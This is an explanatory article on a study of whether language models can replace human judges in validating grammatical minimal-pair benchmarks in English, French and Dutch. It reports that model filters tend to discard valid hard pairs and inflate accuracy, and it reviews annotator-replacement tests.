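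Finding about half of the unsupported labels is not impressive in itself either, since a coin toss would do the same. Larger human panels find no more of them, probably because many of these pairs divide speakers almost evenly. But larger panels raise far fewer false alarms. The F1 score takes both into account:

F1 = 2 × found × correct / (found + correct)

No model validator scores as high as three human judges on either benchmark. On BLiMP, one judge scores 0.239, three judges score 0.331, and the best model validator, Gemini with ratings, scores 0.254. On QFrBLiMP, one judge scores 0.304, three judges score 0.409, and the best model validator, the three-model panel, scores 0.366.

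The evidence for this on BLiMP is weak because there are only 19 unsupported labels, so finding or missing one changes the share found by more than five percentage points. Tang and Qu had preregistered their test, fixing its rules before they saw any results. A full pass required the best model validator to score clearly below three judges. It scored 0.077 lower, but the 95% interval runs from 0.304 lower to 0.150 higher, so the result counted as a weak pass under their rules. They left QFrBLiMP out of this test because its support values were not reliable enough.

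When the target was broadened to include every label with less than 75% support, three judges clearly outscored every forced-choice validator on both benchmarks. The rating validators came closer to the judges' scores.

A third prompt showed the intended label and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it. It found 28% to 40% of the unsupported BLiMP labels, but with more false alarms, and the best F1 score was about the same as one judge's. None of the prompts used step-by-step reasoning or worked examples, which might help.

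### Which pairs the models reject

In the second part of the study, Tang and Qu scored ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters by total log-probability. Their main filter was Gemini's ratings, which had the best F1 score on BLiMP. They looked only at pairs whose label most people supported and compared each tested model's accuracy on flagged and accepted pairs:

gap = accuracy on flagged pairs − accuracy on accepted pairs

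The average gap was −18.9 points, with a 95% interval from −22.1 to −15.8. The gap was negative for every combination of the ten tested models and seven validators, so the filter tends to reject valid pairs that the tested models get wrong.

Deleting all the flagged pairs, supported or not, raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. Some of this rise is legitimate, because the filter also removes unsupported labels, which models often get "wrong" as well. The fairer comparison is with a filter that removes only the pairs whose label most people did not support. These are averages over the ten models:

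| | No filter | Human filter | Gemini filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 78.1% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| QFrBLiMP | 81.9% | 84.4% | 87.8% |

The two filters raise accuracy equally on BLiMP, but the Gemini filter raises it by 3.4 points more on QFrBLiMP. It deletes 426 French pairs, of which 341 have supported labels, and keeps 27 of the 112 pairs whose labels are unsupported.

The overall gap also mostly reflects the French results, because only 23 of the 364 supported pairs that the filter flagged are English. For BLiMP alone, the gap is −15.7 points, with an interval from −28.9 to −2.7.

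Written norms may explain part of the French gap. In one pair, a painter makes good use of *les matériaux* or *les médiums* such as oil and watercolour. Eleven of the 12 judges chose *matériaux*, as the benchmark intends, but all seven validators flagged the pair and eight of the ten tested models preferred *médiums*. The judges had practised with feedback and were choosing the well-written sentence, whereas the rating prompt asked only how acceptable each sentence was. The models may have preferred the more common word. But written norms can't explain the whole gap, because it was even larger with the forced-choice prompt, which did ask about good writing.

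The filter hardly affected the ranking of the models. At most two of the 45 pairs of models changed places, so a benchmark filtered this way could still show which of two models is better. It would be less useful for comparing models with people. On the Romanian benchmark, for example, RoBERT is only 3.7 points behind human speakers, and a filter that added five points would hide that difference.

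### Are pairs that people reject just as hard?

A pair that any validator rejects might be difficult for models, whether the validator is a person or a program. Tang and Qu therefore calculated the same gap for flags from human judges, again using only pairs that the held-out judges supported:

| Who flags | Share of supported pairs flagged | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 judge | 11.4% | −13.7 |
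| 3 judges | 5.9% | −21.7 |
| Gemini, ratings | 19.4% | −19.5 |
| Three-model panel | 4.3% | −32.2 |

Pairs that people reject are hard for the tested models, so much of the main filter's gap is not specific to model validators. A filter that flags many pairs usually includes more easy ones, which makes the gap smaller. The best comparison is therefore between the three-model panel and three human judges, because they flag similar shares of pairs. The panel's gap is 10.5 points larger than the judges' gap, with an interval that excludes zero.

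This suggests that the validators and the tested models share some preferences that people lack, but human carelessness could also contribute. A judge who clicks the wrong sentence flags a pair at random, often an easy one, which shrinks the human gap. Tang and Qu added this comparison after seeing their main results and treat it as exploratory.

### The Dutch replication

They then repeated the study on the 756 rated pairs of BLiMP-NL. They fixed the prompts, the main filter, the tested models and the criteria before collecting any Dutch output. The gap was −13.4 points, with an interval from −21.1 to −5.4. Deleting the flagged pairs raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than deleting pairs at random did.

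The replication confirms that the filter rejects hard pairs, but gives less support to the claim that model validators do this more than people. The gap was −8.5 points with flags from one human rater and −15.6 with flags from three raters, the latter slightly larger than the main filter's gap. All seven model validators had larger gaps than the single rater, but only one of these differences was clearly above zero. Filtering by people and filtering by Gemini again gave almost the same accuracy. So far, only the French benchmark has become easier with the main model filter than with human filtering.

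### Shared errors in other tasks

Tang and Qu suggest that the validators and the tested models fail on the same pairs because they were trained on similar text, and that rare words may play a part, but did not test either explanation. Research on other tasks makes shared errors plausible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

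A minimal pair has only one wrong answer, so two models that fail on the same pair must choose the same answer. The important question is whether they fail on the same pairs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between two kinds of automatic judge, which persisted with each vendor's higher-tier model. These results give little reason to expect a stronger validator to solve this problem, although nobody has tested this on minimal pairs. The tested models also had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones might fail on different pairs.

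*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) is more favorable to using models. In machine translation, models that both wrote and scored a test favored themselves, but leading models could still reliably benchmark open ones when the difference in quality was large. This fits the stable rankings above.

### A test for replacing annotators

Researchers in other fields can already test whether a model may replace a human annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose this procedure:

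1. Leave out one annotator, and for each item compare that person's answer and the model's answer with those of the remaining annotators.
2. Calculate how often the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work, which is 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for trained annotators and 20 for experts.
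4. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets that they tried, none of which concerned grammar.

A model can pass this test without being able to find unsupported labels. For example, a validator that accepted every label in QFrBLiMP would pass, even without the allowance. A typical judge rejects about 14 labels in 100, and most of the other judges agree with about three of those rejections. The validator would therefore do better than the judge on 11 pairs, worse on three and equally well on 86. That makes it at least as good as the judge on 97 pairs, while the judge is at least as good as the validator on 89.

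Calderon and colleagues recognize this weakness. In one of their datasets, 89% of the items have the top score, and a model that always gave that score would pass. Their remedy is to weight the items so that each answer counts equally. If supported and unsupported labels each make up half of the total weight, the judge from the example does better than the validator on half of the unsupported labels and worse on about 12% of the supported ones. The judge's lead is then

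0.5 × 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.19

or 19 points. This is more than the 15-point allowance, so the validator would fail. But the remedy works only if the answers are recorded as accepting or rejecting the label. If they are recorded as "sentence 1" or "sentence 2" in random order, both answers are already equally common and the weights change nothing.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that does not require the same people to judge every item. It repeatedly draws three human answers per item, replaces one with the model's answer and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin. Models passed in 35.3% of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 47.3% with the best prompt for each. On an image dataset with known answers, the test passed eight of the nine setups that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

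Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough. But 100 pairs from a minimal-pair benchmark like BLiMP or QFrBLiMP would contain only about six unsupported labels. Neither test measures whether the validator makes the same errors as the models the benchmark will later evaluate.

### Using models alongside people

Tang and Qu advise against replacing human judges with models for minimal pairs. They recommend that benchmark builders

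- send the pairs that a model flags to people instead of deleting them;
- report how many of the labels that people reject a validator finds, not just its agreement;
- use several human judges, since three had a higher F1 score than any model on both BLiMP and QFrBLiMP;
- describe how they validated the labels and publish every judgment.

Their data also show how much work the first recommendation could save. If people had checked only the 426 French pairs that Gemini's ratings flagged, a quarter of the total, they would have seen 85 of the 112 unsupported labels. Among the unchecked pairs, 2.1% of the labels were unsupported, compared with 6.6% in the whole benchmark. The method works less well on BLiMP, where the 31 flagged pairs include only eight of the 19 unsupported labels. A benchmark builder could also have people judge a random sample of the unflagged pairs to estimate how many unsupported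 labels the model misses.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) supports using models as a first screen. It combined several models and prompts to look for labelling errors in other kinds of datasets. The more confidently the models contradicted a label, the more likely the label was to be wrong. Experts could then check the suspicious items.

Another option is to count a model as one more judge. In *ACORN* (2024), a study of ratings of explanations, adding a model helped when there were one or two human raters, but not when there were three or more. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) is more optimistic, finding that one model predicted a group's views about as well as the combined answers of three to five people. A model can predict the typical answer well because it lacks the variation between individuals. But a benchmark builder also needs to know where people disagree, which a single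 prediction of the typical answer does not show.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a method for calculating how many human labels are needed alongside model ratings to reach a chosen precision. It describes full replacement of human raters as suitable for low-stakes tasks with a well-defined target. Minimal pairs have such a target only if it is the rule in a grammar book, because speakers' acceptability judgments vary.

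Using language models as validators is most tempting for small languages, but they may also be least reliable there. Saetov and Gaynullin tested four large multilingual models on 1,248 Tatar pairs that a native speaker had approved. If the models' choices were used for validation, the best model would reject about 95 of these pairs and the worst about 246. Commercial models may do better, but a benchmark builder would need Tatar speakers to check.
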